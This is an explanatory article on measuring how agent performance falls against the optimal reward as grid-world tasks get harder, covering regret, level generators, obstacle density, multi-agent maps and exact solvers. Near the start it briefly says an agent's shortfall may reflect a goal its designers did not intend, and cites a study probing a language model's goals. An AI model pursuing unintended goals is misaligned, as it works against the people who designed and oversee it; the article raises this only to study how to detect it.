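# Measuring how agent performance falls as tasks get harder, against the optimal reward

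## What a difficulty sweep measures

A difficulty sweep measures how far an agent falls short of the best possible reward as its tasks get harder. An agent is a program that chooses one action after another in a task. The tester raises a difficulty parameter, such as the size of a maze, the density of its obstacles or the number of goals in it, and runs the agent on newly generated tasks at each setting. An algorithm computes the best possible reward on the same tasks, and the tester plots the agent's shortfall against difficulty. Researchers have drawn such curves for small neural networks in mazes, for programs that play games or plan routes, and more recently for language models.

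The method is also relevant to AI safety, because an agent that falls short of the optimal reward may lack skill or may be pursuing a goal its designers didn't intend. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran a difficulty sweep as the first step in working out what a language model was pursuing.

### Grid worlds, rewards and the optimum

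The simplest setting is a grid world, a board of square cells. In Arghal and colleagues' version, each cell is a wall, an open cell or the goal. The agent moves one cell at a time, up, down, left or right, and stays where it is if it tries to move into a wall. An attempt ends when the agent reaches the goal, or fails if the agent hasn't reached it within a set number of actions, called the step limit. A level is a specific board with a start and a goal.

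The state is the agent's situation at a given moment, which here is just the cell it occupies. A policy is the rule by which the agent chooses its next action from what it observes. Policies may involve chance, so the usual notation is $\pi(a \mid s)$, the probability that policy $\pi$ takes action $a$ in state $s$. After each action the environment returns a number, the reward, and the total reward of an attempt is the sum of these numbers. On a level $\ell$, the expected total reward of a policy is

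$$V_\pi(\ell) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} R(s_t, a_t)\right],$$

where $R(s_t, a_t)$ is the reward for taking action $a_t$ in state $s_t$, $T$ is the last step, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over whatever chance there is in the policy and the environment. An optimal policy makes this sum as large as it can be, and the optimal reward is the value it reaches:

$$V^*(\ell) = \max_\pi V_\pi(\ell).$$

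The difference $V^*(\ell) - V_\pi(\ell)$ is the agent's regret. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines regret against any reference policy, and in a difficulty sweep the reference is the optimal policy.

The optimal reward is the maximum over policies that use only the information the agent has. Someone who can see only the corridor ahead in a maze will take wrong turnings that someone with a map would avoid, so it would be unfair to hold them to the map-reader's score. The same maze therefore has a different optimal reward for each person.

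Reinforcement learning methods train an agent by having it try actions, receive rewards and adjust its policy to collect more. Imitation learning instead trains the agent to copy an expert's behaviour, and *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025) notes that the reward is then often missing or unused. A tester can still score an agent trained without a reward against the optimal reward, but the agent was not trained to maximise it.

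The policy is usually a neural network, and three designs are common. A convolutional network applies the same small set of weights at every position of an image or grid, so it can detect a pattern wherever it occurs. A recurrent network processes its input step by step and carries a memory forward, so an action can depend on the whole history of the attempt. A transformer, the design behind today's language models, processes a sequence of items together and computes how much each item should draw on each of the others.

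### From generator to curve

The tester first generates levels procedurally, which means that a program builds each level from a set of rules and some random numbers. This makes the supply of new levels practically unlimited. The best-known example in reinforcement learning is the Procgen Benchmark, which *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019) introduced. A single random number, the seed, determines each Procgen level. Researchers usually train an agent on 200 levels and test it on the full range.

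A difficulty sweep can't rely on seeds alone, because a higher seed doesn't mean a harder level. In *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021) describe this problem for purely random generation in general. To measure performance along one chosen factor, a researcher must first label the levels or take the generator apart. They recommend a compromise in which the researcher sets the factors under study and the generator fills in the rest.

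*Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation* (Justesen, Khalifa and colleagues, 2018) includes a level generator for a version of the video game Zelda in which the player must fetch a key and leave through a door without dying. The generator lays out a maze, removes some of the walls at random, and then places the player, the key, the door and the enemies. A single setting between 0 and 1 controls both the number of enemies and the complexity of the layout. This is convenient, but when an agent's score drops, it is unclear whether the enemies or the layout caused it. *MDP Playground* (Rajan, Borja Diaz and colleagues, 2019) provides a set of toy tasks in which each dimension of difficulty has its own control.

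The tester runs the agent and a reference solver on the same levels, compares their results and plots the comparison against the difficulty parameter. Arghal and colleagues did this with grids of five sizes, from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15, and six obstacle densities, from an open floor to a maze without loops. They generated ten random grids for each combination, making 300 levels. The agent, the language model GPT-OSS-20B, attempted every grid ten times, because it picks its moves partly at random and a single attempt might be unrepresentative. The step limit was one and a half times the optimal path length, the number of steps in the shortest solution. The reference solver was A* search, a standard algorithm for finding shortest paths. They compared moves rather than rewards, measuring the share of the agent's actions that were optimal in the state where it took them.

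The solver needs to run on the same levels the agent faced, because two grids of the same size and density can still differ greatly. The goal may be next to the start in one and at the far end of a winding corridor in the other. Averaging the optimum over different levels would mix these chance differences into the result.

### Why the raw reward misleads

Every level has to be solved because the optimal reward varies between levels, so an agent's reward can fall even when it makes no mistakes. Suppose that reaching the goal gives a reward of 10 and each step subtracts 0.1. Level A has an optimal path of 10 steps, so its optimal reward is 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 9.0. Level B has an optimal path of 60 steps, so its optimal reward is 10 − 0.1 × 60 = 4.0. A perfect agent's reward would therefore drop by more than half from A to B. An agent that scored 4.0 on both levels would look steady, although it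 fell 5.0 short of the optimum on A and reached it on B.

Raw reward can also hide a drop in performance. Justesen and colleagues trained an agent on Zelda levels of difficulty 0.5. It scored 3.45 on new levels of that difficulty and 4.00 on levels of difficulty 1, but its share of the maximum possible score fell from 78 per cent to 58 per cent. The maximum rose from 4.40 to 6.87 because killing enemies earns points and hard levels have more enemies.

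Some reward formulas hide the change altogether. MiniGrid, a widely used package of grid worlds, pays an agent that reaches the goal

$$1 - 0.9 \times \frac{\text{steps taken}}{\text{step limit}},$$

and, as *Avoidance Learning Using Observational Reinforcement Learning* (2019) points out, larger environments have higher step limits. Take a 10-step route under a limit of 100 and a 40-step route under a limit of 400. Both earn 0.91. Whether either route was the shortest one available, the reward doesn't reveal.

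Discounting causes a similar problem. Many reinforcement-learning set-ups multiply a reward by a factor slightly below 1 for every step before it arrives, which encourages agents to finish quickly. With a factor of 0.99 and a goal worth 1, a perfect agent gets about 0.90 for a 10-step level and 0.55 for a 60-step one. So the curve can fall even when the agent plays perfectly and the task has no explicit penalty per step.

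### Training at every difficulty, or training once

The word "sweep" refers to two different experiments. In the first, the researcher trains a new agent from scratch at each difficulty and tests it there, which shows whether a training method can learn harder tasks. The Behaviour Suite, a collection of small diagnostic tasks for learning algorithms, works this way. In the second, the researcher trains one agent on easy levels and tests it on harder ones, which measures extrapolation, meaning performance on levels harder than any in training. If an agent scores poorly on large mazes, the first experiment shows that the method doesn't learn large mazes, while the second shows that what the agent learned on small mazes doesn't carry over.

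The Zelda results of Justesen and colleagues contain a small piece of each experiment. The percentages are shares of the maximum score.

| Training | Tested at difficulty 0.5 | Tested at difficulty 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty 0.5, 60 million steps | 3.45 (78%) | 4.00 (58%) |
| Difficulty 1, 60 million steps | 0.27 (6%) | 3.56 (52%) |
| Difficulty 1, 100 million steps | 3.05 (69%) | 4.38 (64%) |

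When new agents are trained at each difficulty, for 60 million steps each time, performance falls from 78 to 52 per cent. When agents are trained only at difficulty 0.5, it falls from 78 to 58 per cent. On the hard levels, agents trained only on easier ones did slightly better than agents trained on the hard levels themselves. I would not rely on the size of that gap, because each row comes from four training runs, but it shows that the two curves can differ.

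The curve from fresh training also depends on how much training each agent gets. Another 40 million steps raised the agent at difficulty 1 from 52 to 64 per cent of the maximum on its own levels. The order of the levels can matter even more. In Frogs, a game about crossing roads and rivers, an agent trained only at difficulty 1 never won on the hard test levels. Another agent, whose training levels got harder when it won and easier when it lost, won 57 per cent of the time on the same test. A score of zero at some difficulty may therefore reflect the training schedule rather than a limit of the network.

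When an agent is trained once and then tested on harder levels, those levels are also unfamiliar. *Extrapolation in Gridworld Markov-Decision Processes* (Charniak, 2020) shows how much unfamiliarity alone can matter. Its test grids were the same 7 by 7 size as the training grids, had no inner walls, and differed only in the position of the goal. An agent that completed 72 per cent of its 16 training levels completed 5 per cent of the new ones, mostly because it shuttled between neighbouring cells. Charniak then switched to a different learning algorithm, centred the agent's view of the board on the agent itself, and built the symmetries of the grid into the network. Completion on new levels rose to 100 per cent, with routes on average 0.14 steps longer than the shortest, so the new levels were easy even though the first agent had failed most of them. A train-once sweep therefore needs a baseline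 of unseen levels at the training difficulty, or it will attribute to difficulty a drop that novelty alone can cause.

We should expect agents to lose some performance beyond their training range. In *Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Packer, Gao and colleagues (2018) varied the physics of simple control tasks and found that agents did fairly well on values inside the range they had trained on (interpolation) and less well outside it. Kirk and colleagues see no reason to expect standard reinforcement learning to handle entirely unseen values correctly unless the designer builds in prior knowledge or lets the agent adapt as it goes.

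How far an agent extrapolates depends on which difficulty parameter increases. The model in *Thinking in Frames* (2026) did well on mazes larger than those it was trained on, but its accuracy fell to between 36 and 42 per cent when the paths were longer. *In- and Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Reasoning in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) tests map size and the distance from start to goal separately. *Self-Predictive Representations for Combinatorial Generalization in Behavioral Cloning* (2025), a study of imitation learning, keeps the maze the same and moves the goal farther away along the shortest path. Every method's success drops off past a certain distance.

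Testing an off-the-shelf language model resembles the train-once design, because the same fixed model is tested at every setting. But its training text may have included mazes of many sizes, so there is no clear point beyond which its performance counts as extrapolation.

### What a single average leaves out

An ordinary benchmark runs a system on a fixed collection of tasks and reports the mean score. Suppose one agent solves all type A levels and no type B levels, while another solves half of each. On a benchmark with equal numbers of both types, each agent scores 50 per cent. If the mix changes to nine type A levels for every type B level, the first agent scores 90 per cent and the second still scores 50. *On the Measure of a Model* (2025) makes the same objection more generally, arguing that systems with equal means can have different curves of success against difficulty, and that the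 mean can't predict what happens when the mix of difficulties changes.

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, put this into a formula. If $s(z)$ is a model's expected score on items of difficulty $z$, a benchmark with $n$ items of difficulties $z_1, \dots, z_n$ reports

$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s(z_i).$$

The average depends on both the model's curve $s$ and the points $z_i$ chosen by whoever assembled the benchmark. Sun and colleagues examined 25 popular benchmarks and found that in ten of them, the items would have to move by an average of at least a tenth of the full difficulty range to be evenly spread.

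Performance can be plotted against difficulty for ordinary benchmarks too. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) sorts the results of the language model Llama-3.1-405B on 16,108 test items by how much knowledge of natural science each item requires, and takes the model's ability to be the level at which it succeeds half the time. That paper gets difficulty by annotating existing items, and Sun and colleagues infer it from which models fail which items. In a sweep, the tester sets the difficulty parameter before any agent runs. A sweep also needs a solver, because the best possible reward can drop from 9.0 to 4.0 as levels get harder, while a right answer to a quiz question earns full marks at any difficulty.

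Like fixed benchmarks, sweeps can miss an improvement that falls between the difficulties they test. Sun and colleagues prove that if an improvement covers a range of difficulty no wider than the largest gap between items, no statistical test can be guaranteed to detect it better than chance, however often one repeats the evaluation. A sweep that jumps from 7 by 7 grids to 15 by 15 grids has such a gap. It is easy to narrow because the generator can produce 11 by 11 grids, while the maintainers of a fixed benchmark have to write new questions.

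## The difficulty parameters and what each one changes

A 15 by 15 grid usually has a longer shortest route than a 7 by 7 grid and more cells the agent could be in, and the agent may have to read more cells before each move. Raising the obstacle density or the number of goals also changes several things at once. The table gives the usual effects for a single agent on a grid.

| Effect on | Larger map | More random obstacles | More goals, in any order |
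|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal path length | Grows with the side | Grows with the detours | Grows, but more slowly than the number of goals |
| Number of states | Grows with the square of the side | Shrinks with the number of open cells | Doubles with each goal |
| Choices per step | Almost unchanged | Fewer open moves | Same moves, more goals to head for |
| Input size | Grows with the area, unless the agent has a fixed window | Unchanged | Almost unchanged |
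| Memory demand, if the view is limited | More territory to remember | More dead ends to remember | Goals already visited |

### Map size

On an open board with $n$ cells a side, walking between opposite corners takes $2(n-1)$ steps. Going from 7 to 15 cells a side lengthens this route from 12 steps to 28, a factor of 2.3, while the number of cells goes from 49 to 225, a factor of 4.6. Route length also grows more slowly than the number of cells on boards with moderate numbers of obstacles. *Theta* (2014), which compares path-planning algorithms, includes random grids with 30 per cent of the cells blocked. Routes on these grids averaged about 115 cell widths at 100 by 100 cells and about 580 at 500 by 500, roughly a fivefold increase, while the number of cells grew 25-fold.

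How the tester presents the map determines whether the agent has to read all those cells. *Datasets for Studying Generalization from Easy to Hard Examples* (2021) represents an $n$ by $n$ maze as a square image $2n+6$ pixels wide, so a 9 by 9 maze takes 576 pixels and a 19 by 19 maze takes 1,936. Arghal and colleagues wrote their grids as text, with one token (the unit of text a language model reads) for each cell.

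A fixed window keeps the input the same size as the map grows, but the agent sees a smaller share of the map. A window of 11 by 11 cells covers 3 per cent of a 64 by 64 map, and the agent has to explore the rest and remember what it found. The tester can remove the need to remember by recording the agent's findings in the prompt. *Represented but Not Used* (2026), a study of language models on partly hidden grids, does this by listing every free cell and obstacle that the agent has confirmed so far.

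Map size can still affect an agent through its other inputs. *PRIMAL* (Sartoretti, Kerr and colleagues, 2018) trained teams of robots to find routes, giving each robot a 10 by 10 view plus the direction and distance of its goal. The robots trained on maps of up to 70 cells a side and did extremely poorly on maps of 80 or more. Success on the larger maps improved drastically when the researchers capped the distance input at 75, so much of the apparent effect of size came from distances outside the training range.

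### Number of goals

An agent with several goals must track which ones it has visited. Each goal is either visited or not, so a map with $N$ open cells and $k$ goals has $N \times 2^k$ states. An open 10 by 10 board has 3,200 states with five goals and 102,400 with ten. The length of the shortest route grows much more slowly, roughly with the square root of $k$ on an open board, because an extra goal tends to lie near a route the agent would take anyway.

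The hard part is choosing the order of the goals. Five goals allow 120 orders and ten allow about 3.6 million. Finding the best one is a version of the travelling salesman problem, for which nobody knows an algorithm that is fast on every large instance. If the level fixes the order, as when a locked door forces the agent to fetch a key first, the agent only needs to keep track of which goal comes next. Two sweeps over the number of goals can therefore test quite different abilities.

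### Why random obstacles don't make maps steadily harder

The simplest way to add obstacles is to block each cell at random with the same probability. At low densities, the agent steps around the occasional obstacle and its route stays nearly straight. As the density rises, routes wind more and dead ends become more common. Eventually the open cells split into separate regions, and the start and goal are often in different ones.

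Percolation theory, the study of how random systems connect, gives a threshold for this. On a very large grid where the agent can move in four directions, a connected open region spans the map only if more than about 59.27 per cent of the cells are open, that is, if fewer than about 41 per cent are blocked. No exact formula for this threshold is known. *Results for a critical threshold, the correction-to-scaling exponent and susceptibility amplitude ratio* (Ziff, 2011) reviews several decades of numerical estimates.

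The threshold is nearly the same on small grids. Mertens (2021), in *Exact Percolation Probability on the Square Lattice*, calculated that exactly half of all random grids have an open path from top to bottom when 41.6 per cent of cells are blocked on 8 by 8 grids, and 40.9 per cent on 24 by 24 grids. But small grids change from mostly crossable to mostly uncrossable more gradually. The range of densities over which this happens shrinks roughly as $n^{-3/4}$, where $n$ is the number of cells per side, so it is about five times narrower for 64 by 64 grids than for 8 by 8 grids. At 45 per cent blocked, a fair number of 8 by 8 grids still have a path across, but hardly any 64 by 64 grids do.

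The threshold also depends on how the agent moves. Malarz and Galam, in *Square lattice site percolation at increasing ranges of neighbor interactions*, found that it is 40.7 per cent open cells, or about 59 per cent blocked, when diagonal neighbours count as connected. Large random maps with half their cells blocked are therefore mostly solvable for an agent that can move diagonally and mostly unsolvable for one that can't.

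The hardest solvable maps should be near the threshold, where the open cells still connect but only through a few narrow gaps. *POGEMA* (Skrynnik, Andreychuk and colleagues, 2022), a benchmark for several agents on a shared map, puts the greatest difficulty between 30 and 40 per cent obstacles. The paper describes maps with fewer obstacles as trivial and notes that maps with more split into separate components. Sartoretti and colleagues trained on maps with obstacle densities drawn from 0 to 50 per cent, with 33 per cent the most likely.

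Ren, Ewing and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Hardness in Multi-Agent Pathfinding*, describe a similar peak for a standard class of logic puzzles, which take longest to solve near the point where they switch from mostly solvable to mostly unsolvable. But they also say that nobody has formally studied such a transition for several agents on a shared map, so the range of 30 to 40 per cent is based on the geometry and the designers' judgement. Density alone doesn't determine difficulty, since Ren and colleagues show maps with the same number of obstacles and the same starts and goals on which one algorithm's running times differ dramatically.

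### What happens to the unsolvable maps

Placing obstacles at random can produce maps with no route. *Benchmarking Metric Ground Navigation* (2020) generates test courses for ground robots and checks each map with a flood fill, which spreads from one endpoint through neighbouring open cells. If the fill doesn't reach the other endpoint, the program discards the map.

Discarding maps with no route changes the sample, because the maps that survive have fewer obstacles than average or more favourable arrangements of them. For example, a 3 by 3 board with the start and goal in opposite corners has seven other cells. If each is blocked with probability one half, 51 of the 128 equally likely boards have a route. On those 51, an average of 34 per cent of the seven cells are blocked, so a curve that plots them at 50 per cent overstates their obstacle density. On large maps, discarding hardly changes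 the overall density, but the start and goal in the surviving maps are still unusually well connected or close together.

Sartoretti and colleagues instead placed each robot in the same connected region as its goal. Beyond the threshold, these regions are small and the routes are short, so an agent's success can rise again as the density increases. Testers should report the share of maps they discarded and the mean optimal path length at each density, so that readers can spot both effects.

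### Mazes that start out connected

Many generators avoid unsolvable mazes by carving passages. They start with all the walls in place and open them until exactly one route connects any two cells, so the maze has no loops. They can then open more walls at random, and each new opening adds a loop without cutting off the goal. *A Configurable Library for Generating and Manipulating Maze Datasets* (Ivanitskiy, Shah and colleagues, 2023) describes a library that generates both kinds of maze. *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks* (2024) uses this library with a setting $p$, the probability of opening each remaining wall. At $p=0$ the maze has no loops, and at $p=1$ it has no inner walls.

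The density in Arghal and colleagues' grids runs the other way, from 0 for an open floor to 1 for a maze without loops. It is not the share of blocked cells. To see the difference, take a carved maze with $m$ rooms along each side, drawn so that walls and passages fill whole cells. The board is $2m-1$ cells wide. It has $m^2$ rooms, and carving opens $m^2-1$ passages between them, which leaves

$$(2m-1)^2 - m^2 - (m^2-1) = 2(m-1)^2$$

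walls. With seven rooms a side, that is 72 walls on a board of 169 cells, or 43 per cent, and the share approaches 50 per cent as the maze grows. Obstacles scattered at random at those densities would cut most large maps to pieces. In a random-obstacle generator, a density of 0.4 is close to the hardest setting. In Arghal and colleagues' grids, 0.4 is still nearer to the open floor than to the full maze, and 1 is a perfectly solvable map.

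The carving algorithm also affects difficulty. *Beyond Semantics* (2025) compares several at the same maze size. Depth-first search carves until it hits a dead end and then backtracks, which produces long corridors with few branches. Kruskal's algorithm removes random walls between unconnected parts of the maze, which favours short connections and dead ends. Mazes with many junctions give the agent more chances to go wrong than long corridors, which take many steps but few decisions.

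Maze size can be counted in two ways. *Datasets for Studying Generalization from Easy to Hard Examples* counts rooms and the spaces between them, while Ivanitskiy and colleagues count only rooms. A maze that is 9 by 9 under the first method is 5 by 5 under the second.

### Several agents on one map

POGEMA keeps the obstacle density at 30 per cent and varies the density of agents. Its four difficulty levels, from easy to extra-hard, place agents on 2.2, 4.5, 8.9 or 17.8 per cent of the open cells. Each agent is guaranteed a route to its goal if no other agent blocks it. The maps have 8, 16, 32 or 64 cells a side, and the step limit is eight times the side, or 64 to 512 steps.

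Skrynnik and colleagues tested a simple planner on the three smaller sizes. Each agent plans its own route with A* search, treats the other agents as obstacles and replans after every move. If it finds no route, it steps to the neighbouring cell closest to its goal. If it starts moving back and forth, it waits half the time. The table shows the share of maps solved, with the number of agents in brackets.

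| Cells a side | Easy (2.2%) | Normal (4.5%) | Hard (8.9%) | Extra-hard (17.8%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 100% (1) | 100% (2) | 100% (4) | 92% (8) |
| 16 | 100% (4) | 100% (8) | 100% (16) | 84% (32) |
| 32 | 98% (16) | 96% (32) | 80% (64) | 22% (128) |

Whether a larger map is harder depends on what the tester holds fixed. At the extra-hard density, enlarging the map from 16 to 32 cells a side cuts success from 84 to 22 per cent. If the number of agents is instead held at 32, the same enlargement raises success from 84 to 96 per cent, because the agents have more room.

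Part of the drop at fixed density is also arithmetic. Suppose a map counts as solved only when every agent arrives, and agents fail independently. Then an 84 per cent success rate with 32 agents means each agent succeeds 99.5 per cent of the time, and a 22 per cent rate with 128 agents means each succeeds 98.8 per cent of the time. Agents in a traffic jam don't fail independently, but the calculation shows how a small change in each agent's success rate can cause a large change in the share of maps solved.

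The effect of a setting also depends on the agent. Without the two rules for stuck agents, the planner solved only 38 per cent of the easy 32 by 32 maps.

Results from different papers are hard to combine when their settings differ widely. *Where Paths Collide* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reviews more than 200 papers on routing several agents. Researchers typically tested classical algorithms on larger problems, with grids of up to 200 by 200 and more than 1,000 agents. They tested learned policies mostly with 10 to 100 agents.

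### One parameter at a time, or every combination

A tester can use a one-at-a-time design, which moves each parameter in turn away from a baseline setting, or a full-grid design, which runs every combination. With $k$ parameters and $v$ values of each, a one-at-a-time design needs $1 + k(v-1)$ settings and a full grid needs $v^k$. For three parameters with five values each, that is 13 settings one at a time and 125 as a full grid. Arghal and colleagues needed 3,000 attempts for their full grid of five sizes and six densities. A one-at-a-time design would have needed 10 settings and 1,000 attempts.

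Varying one difficulty parameter at a time can miss a large interaction between parameters. From a baseline of POGEMA's easy 8 by 8 maps, raising the size to 32 lowers the planner's success to 98 per cent, and raising the crowding to extra-hard lowers it to 92 per cent. Making both changes lowers it to 22 per cent, far below the roughly 90 per cent expected if the two effects simply multiplied.

Arghal and colleagues tested every combination of their parameters. After controlling for the other factors, they found that the agent's accuracy fell most steadily with grid size and density, and that distance to the goal mattered much only on the larger grids. In a separate check, rotating or reflecting a grid, which leaves its difficulty unchanged, made no significant difference. Testing every combination isn't always possible, because the parameters can limit each other. Sartoretti and colleagues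 combined five map sizes, four densities and teams of 4 to 1,024 robots, but placed at most 32 robots on a 10 by 10 map.

MarsExplorer, which Koutras, Kapoutsis and colleagues (2021), in *MarsExplorer*, introduced, is a full grid with three parameters. A simulated robot has to explore unknown terrain on a 21 by 21 grid, so in effect every cell is a goal. The difficulty setting is a vector with three parts:

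- placement, with three values, is how far the obstacles may stray from a regular layout of three rows and three columns;
- shape, with two values, controls how large an area each obstacle may cover;
- bonus, with two values, determines whether the robot gets an extra reward for finishing and an extra penalty for failing.

The researchers trained an agent at each of the 12 combinations, then ran each agent's best policy 100 times. Shape had the largest effect on learning. Agents facing the simpler shapes learned at similar speeds and reached the highest scores, whatever the other settings. Scores dropped with the larger shapes, and ended only a little above 0.6 (the theoretical maximum is 1) when placement was also at its most irregular. The bonus made little difference, except that learning was slower in one of the hardest combinations.

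This ranking depends on how big the steps are. One step in shape may change the terrain more than one step in placement, and the two have no common unit. The bonus is a different kind of parameter because it changes only the reward, not the terrain. Koutras and colleagues kept map size out of the vector and tested it separately, on grids of 42 and 84 cells a side at a single difficulty setting.

### Changing size without changing path length

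Neither design separates map size from optimal path length, because larger maps have longer routes by default. To separate them, the tester has to choose goals by their distance from the start. The program picks a start, works outwards one step at a time to find the distance to every open cell, and picks a goal at random from the cells exactly $L$ steps away. Using the same $L$ on every map size keeps the optimal path length constant.

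*Chain-of-Sketch* (2024) does the reverse with the same kind of calculation. It keeps maze size constant and makes harder test mazes by choosing an end cell whose distance from the start is within 20 steps of the maximum. One filter in Ivanitskiy and colleagues' library sets only a minimum path length, which isn't enough to separate path length from maze size because larger mazes will still have longer routes on average.

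The smallest map limits the choice of route length $L$. On an open 7 by 7 board, no shortest route is longer than 12 steps, and a 12-step route has to run between opposite corners, while on a 15 by 15 board it could run almost anywhere. A shorter $L$ makes the two boards more alike but limits the test to short routes.

Routes of equal length can differ in how many plausible wrong turns they have. *Case-Based Subgoaling in Real-Time Heuristic Search for Video Game Pathfinding* (2014) measures this by dividing the number of cells A* search examines by the number of steps in the optimal path. Across 1,000 problems on four large game maps, the ratio ranged from 1, where the search went straight to the goal, to about 200, with a median of 36. A tester could match levels on this ratio as well as on path length. But each added criterion excludes more of the generator's levels, and the large maps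 that remain become less typical of large maps in general.

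## Computing the best achievable reward

How hard it is to compute the optimal reward depends on the task. On a visible grid with one goal, a computer can find it almost instantly. With 20 goals, the computation takes hundreds of millions of operations per level. For some tasks nobody can compute the optimal reward, so testers compare agents with the best known solution or with human players instead.

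### One goal and predictable moves

If moves are deterministic and all carry the same penalty, breadth-first search finds a shortest path to the goal. It labels the start 0, the open cells next to it 1, their unlabelled open neighbours 2, and so on until it reaches the goal. The goal's label is the number of steps in the path, and the optimal reward is the goal's reward minus the total penalty for those steps.

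The same search, run outwards from the goal, labels every cell with its distance to the goal. A move is optimal if it takes the agent to a cell whose label is one lower. This lets a tester judge every move an agent makes, including those after a wrong turn.

Breadth-first search can miss the best route when some moves carry larger penalties than others. Suppose entering a dry cell carries a penalty of 1 and entering a muddy cell carries a penalty of 5. A four-step route with two muddy cells has a total penalty of 12, while a six-step dry route has a total of 6, but breadth-first search picks the four-step route. Dijkstra's algorithm always continues from the cell with the lowest total penalty so far. As long as no penalty is negative, it finds the route with the lowest total.

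A* search, which Arghal and colleagues used, adds an estimate of the remaining cost. It always continues from the cell with the lowest value of

$$f(s) = g(s) + h(s),$$

where $g(s)$ is the cost of the best route found so far from the start to $s$, and $h(s)$ is the estimated cost from $s$ to the goal. A common estimate on a grid is the number of columns plus the number of rows between the cell and the goal. With moves in four directions this is never too high, because walls can only make the route longer. An estimate that is never too high is called admissible, and with one A* finds an optimal route whenever a route exists. If the agent can also move diagonally at the same cost per step, the estimate can be too high, because one diagonal step crosses a row and a column at once. A* may then return a route that isn't the shortest, with no warning to the tester.

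The solver also has to use the same moves as the agent. In MiniGrid, each left or right turn is a separate action, so a route of ten cells with two turns takes 12 actions. The search state must therefore include the direction the agent faces, along with any key it carries and any door it has opened.

Even an exact search finds only the best plan its rules allow, so it can miss better plans if the task permits moves that the search does not. *Symbolic Planning and Multi-Agent Path Finding in Extremely Dense Environments* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested five methods for planning how to move tightly packed storage blocks in a warehouse to get target blocks to their goals. One method searches through arrangements of the blocks but moves only one block at a time. On average, its plans had 1.48 times the cost of the lowest-cost plan found by any of the five methods, and 2.66 times on 10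 by 10 grids with 13 target blocks. The one-block restriction is probably the main reason, since target blocks add to the cost while they wait.

### Moves with uncertain results

On a slippery floor, the shortest route may not be the best one. Suppose reaching the goal earns 10 and each step subtracts 0.1. A six-step route passes a pit three times, and each time the agent has a 10 per cent chance of slipping in, which ends the attempt. A ten-step route is completely safe. The agent survives the short route with probability $0.9^3$, or about 73 per cent, so its expected reward is below 7.3. The safe route earns 9.0, which is the optimal reward. A search that ignored slipping would return 9.4, which is higher than any policy can average.

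An agent that takes the short route and survives earns 9.4 on that attempt. When the outcomes of moves are uncertain, testers therefore have to compare the optimum with the agent's average reward over many attempts.

Value iteration computes the optimum for such tasks. It starts with an estimate of zero for every state and repeatedly applies the update

$$V_{i+1}(s) = \max_a \left[ R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V_i(s') \right].$$

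Here $P(s' \mid s,a)$ is the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. For each action, the update adds the immediate reward to the average value of the states that might follow, then keeps the highest total. Each update spreads information about the goal one step outwards.

The usual stopping rule looks at the largest change in any state's estimate. Once this falls below

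$$\frac{\varepsilon(1-\gamma)}{\gamma},$$

every estimate is within $\varepsilon$ of the true optimum. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a desired accuracy of 0.01, the change has to fall to about 0.0001. Stopping as soon as the change falls below 0.01 could leave an error of almost 1, as much as the whole reward in a task where the goal is worth 1.

The rule doesn't work without discounting, because $1-\gamma$ is then zero. But a task with a step limit doesn't need the rule, because if the estimates start at zero, then after $T$ undiscounted updates they are exactly the best expected rewards with $T$ steps left.

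### Several goals

An agent that must visit several goals can lose many steps by visiting them in a poor order. Suppose it starts at 0 on a line, with goals at +1, −2 and +5. If it always heads for the nearest remaining goal, it goes to +1 (1 step), then −2 (3 steps), then +5 (7 steps), 11 steps in total. The shortest route goes to −2 (2 steps) and then to +5 (7 steps), reaching +1 on the way, 9 steps in total. A tester who used the nearest-goal rule as the reference would rate an 11-step agent as perfect, and a 9-step agent would appear to beat the optimum.

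The Held-Karp method, which Michael Held and Richard Karp published in 1962, avoids checking every order of visits, because the best way to finish the trip depends only on which goals the agent has visited and where it is now.

The method first uses breadth-first search to find the distance $d(i,j)$ between every pair of goals, and from the start to each goal. Let $C(S,j)$ be the fewest steps needed to visit every goal in the set $S$ and finish at goal $j$. If $j$ is the only goal in the set, this is the distance from the start to $j$. For larger sets,

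$$C(S,j) = \min_{i \in S,\; i \neq j} \left[ C(S \setminus \{j\}, i) + d(i,j) \right],$$

where $S \setminus \{j\}$ is the set without $j$. In other words, the method tries each goal that could have come just before $j$ and keeps the cheapest.

In the example, the agent can visit +1 and −2 in 4 steps if it finishes at −2, or in 5 steps if it finishes at +1. Going on to +5 takes 7 more steps from −2 but only 4 from +1, so the totals are 11 and 9. The method must keep both intermediate results because the shorter one leads to the longer full route. Full routes that end at −2 or +1 take at least 12 steps, so the optimum is 9.

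Held-Karp takes about $k^2 2^k$ operations for $k$ goals. Ten goals require about 102,000 operations, compared with 3.6 million possible orders, and 20 goals require about 419 million, compared with 2.4 billion billion orders. At 100 million operations or orders per second, a 20-goal level would take about four seconds with Held-Karp and more than 700 years by checking every order. A 30-goal level would take nearly three hours with Held-Karp and need a table with about 32 billion entries.

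The method assumes that visiting a goal doesn't change the map. If a goal is a key that opens a door, the distances change during the attempt, and the tester has to search over states that include the key and the door.

### When there isn't time for every goal

A step limit can force the agent to choose which goals to collect. Suppose the same line has a limit of six steps, +1 and −2 are worth 1 each, and +5 is worth 3. Visiting all three takes nine steps, so the agent has to leave one out. The best choice is +1 and +5, which takes five steps and earns 4. An agent that started on the shortest route through all three goals would go to −2 first. It would then have four steps left, enough to reach +1 but not +5, and would earn only 2.

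Researchers call this the orienteering problem, after the sport. The Held-Karp table already contains the answer. To find it, the tester discards every set of goals that takes longer than the limit and picks the most valuable set that remains.

A penalty per step has a similar effect even without a limit. Visiting −2 as well as the other two goals adds four steps, so if the agent can stop at any time, −2 is worth collecting only if its reward exceeds the penalty for four steps.

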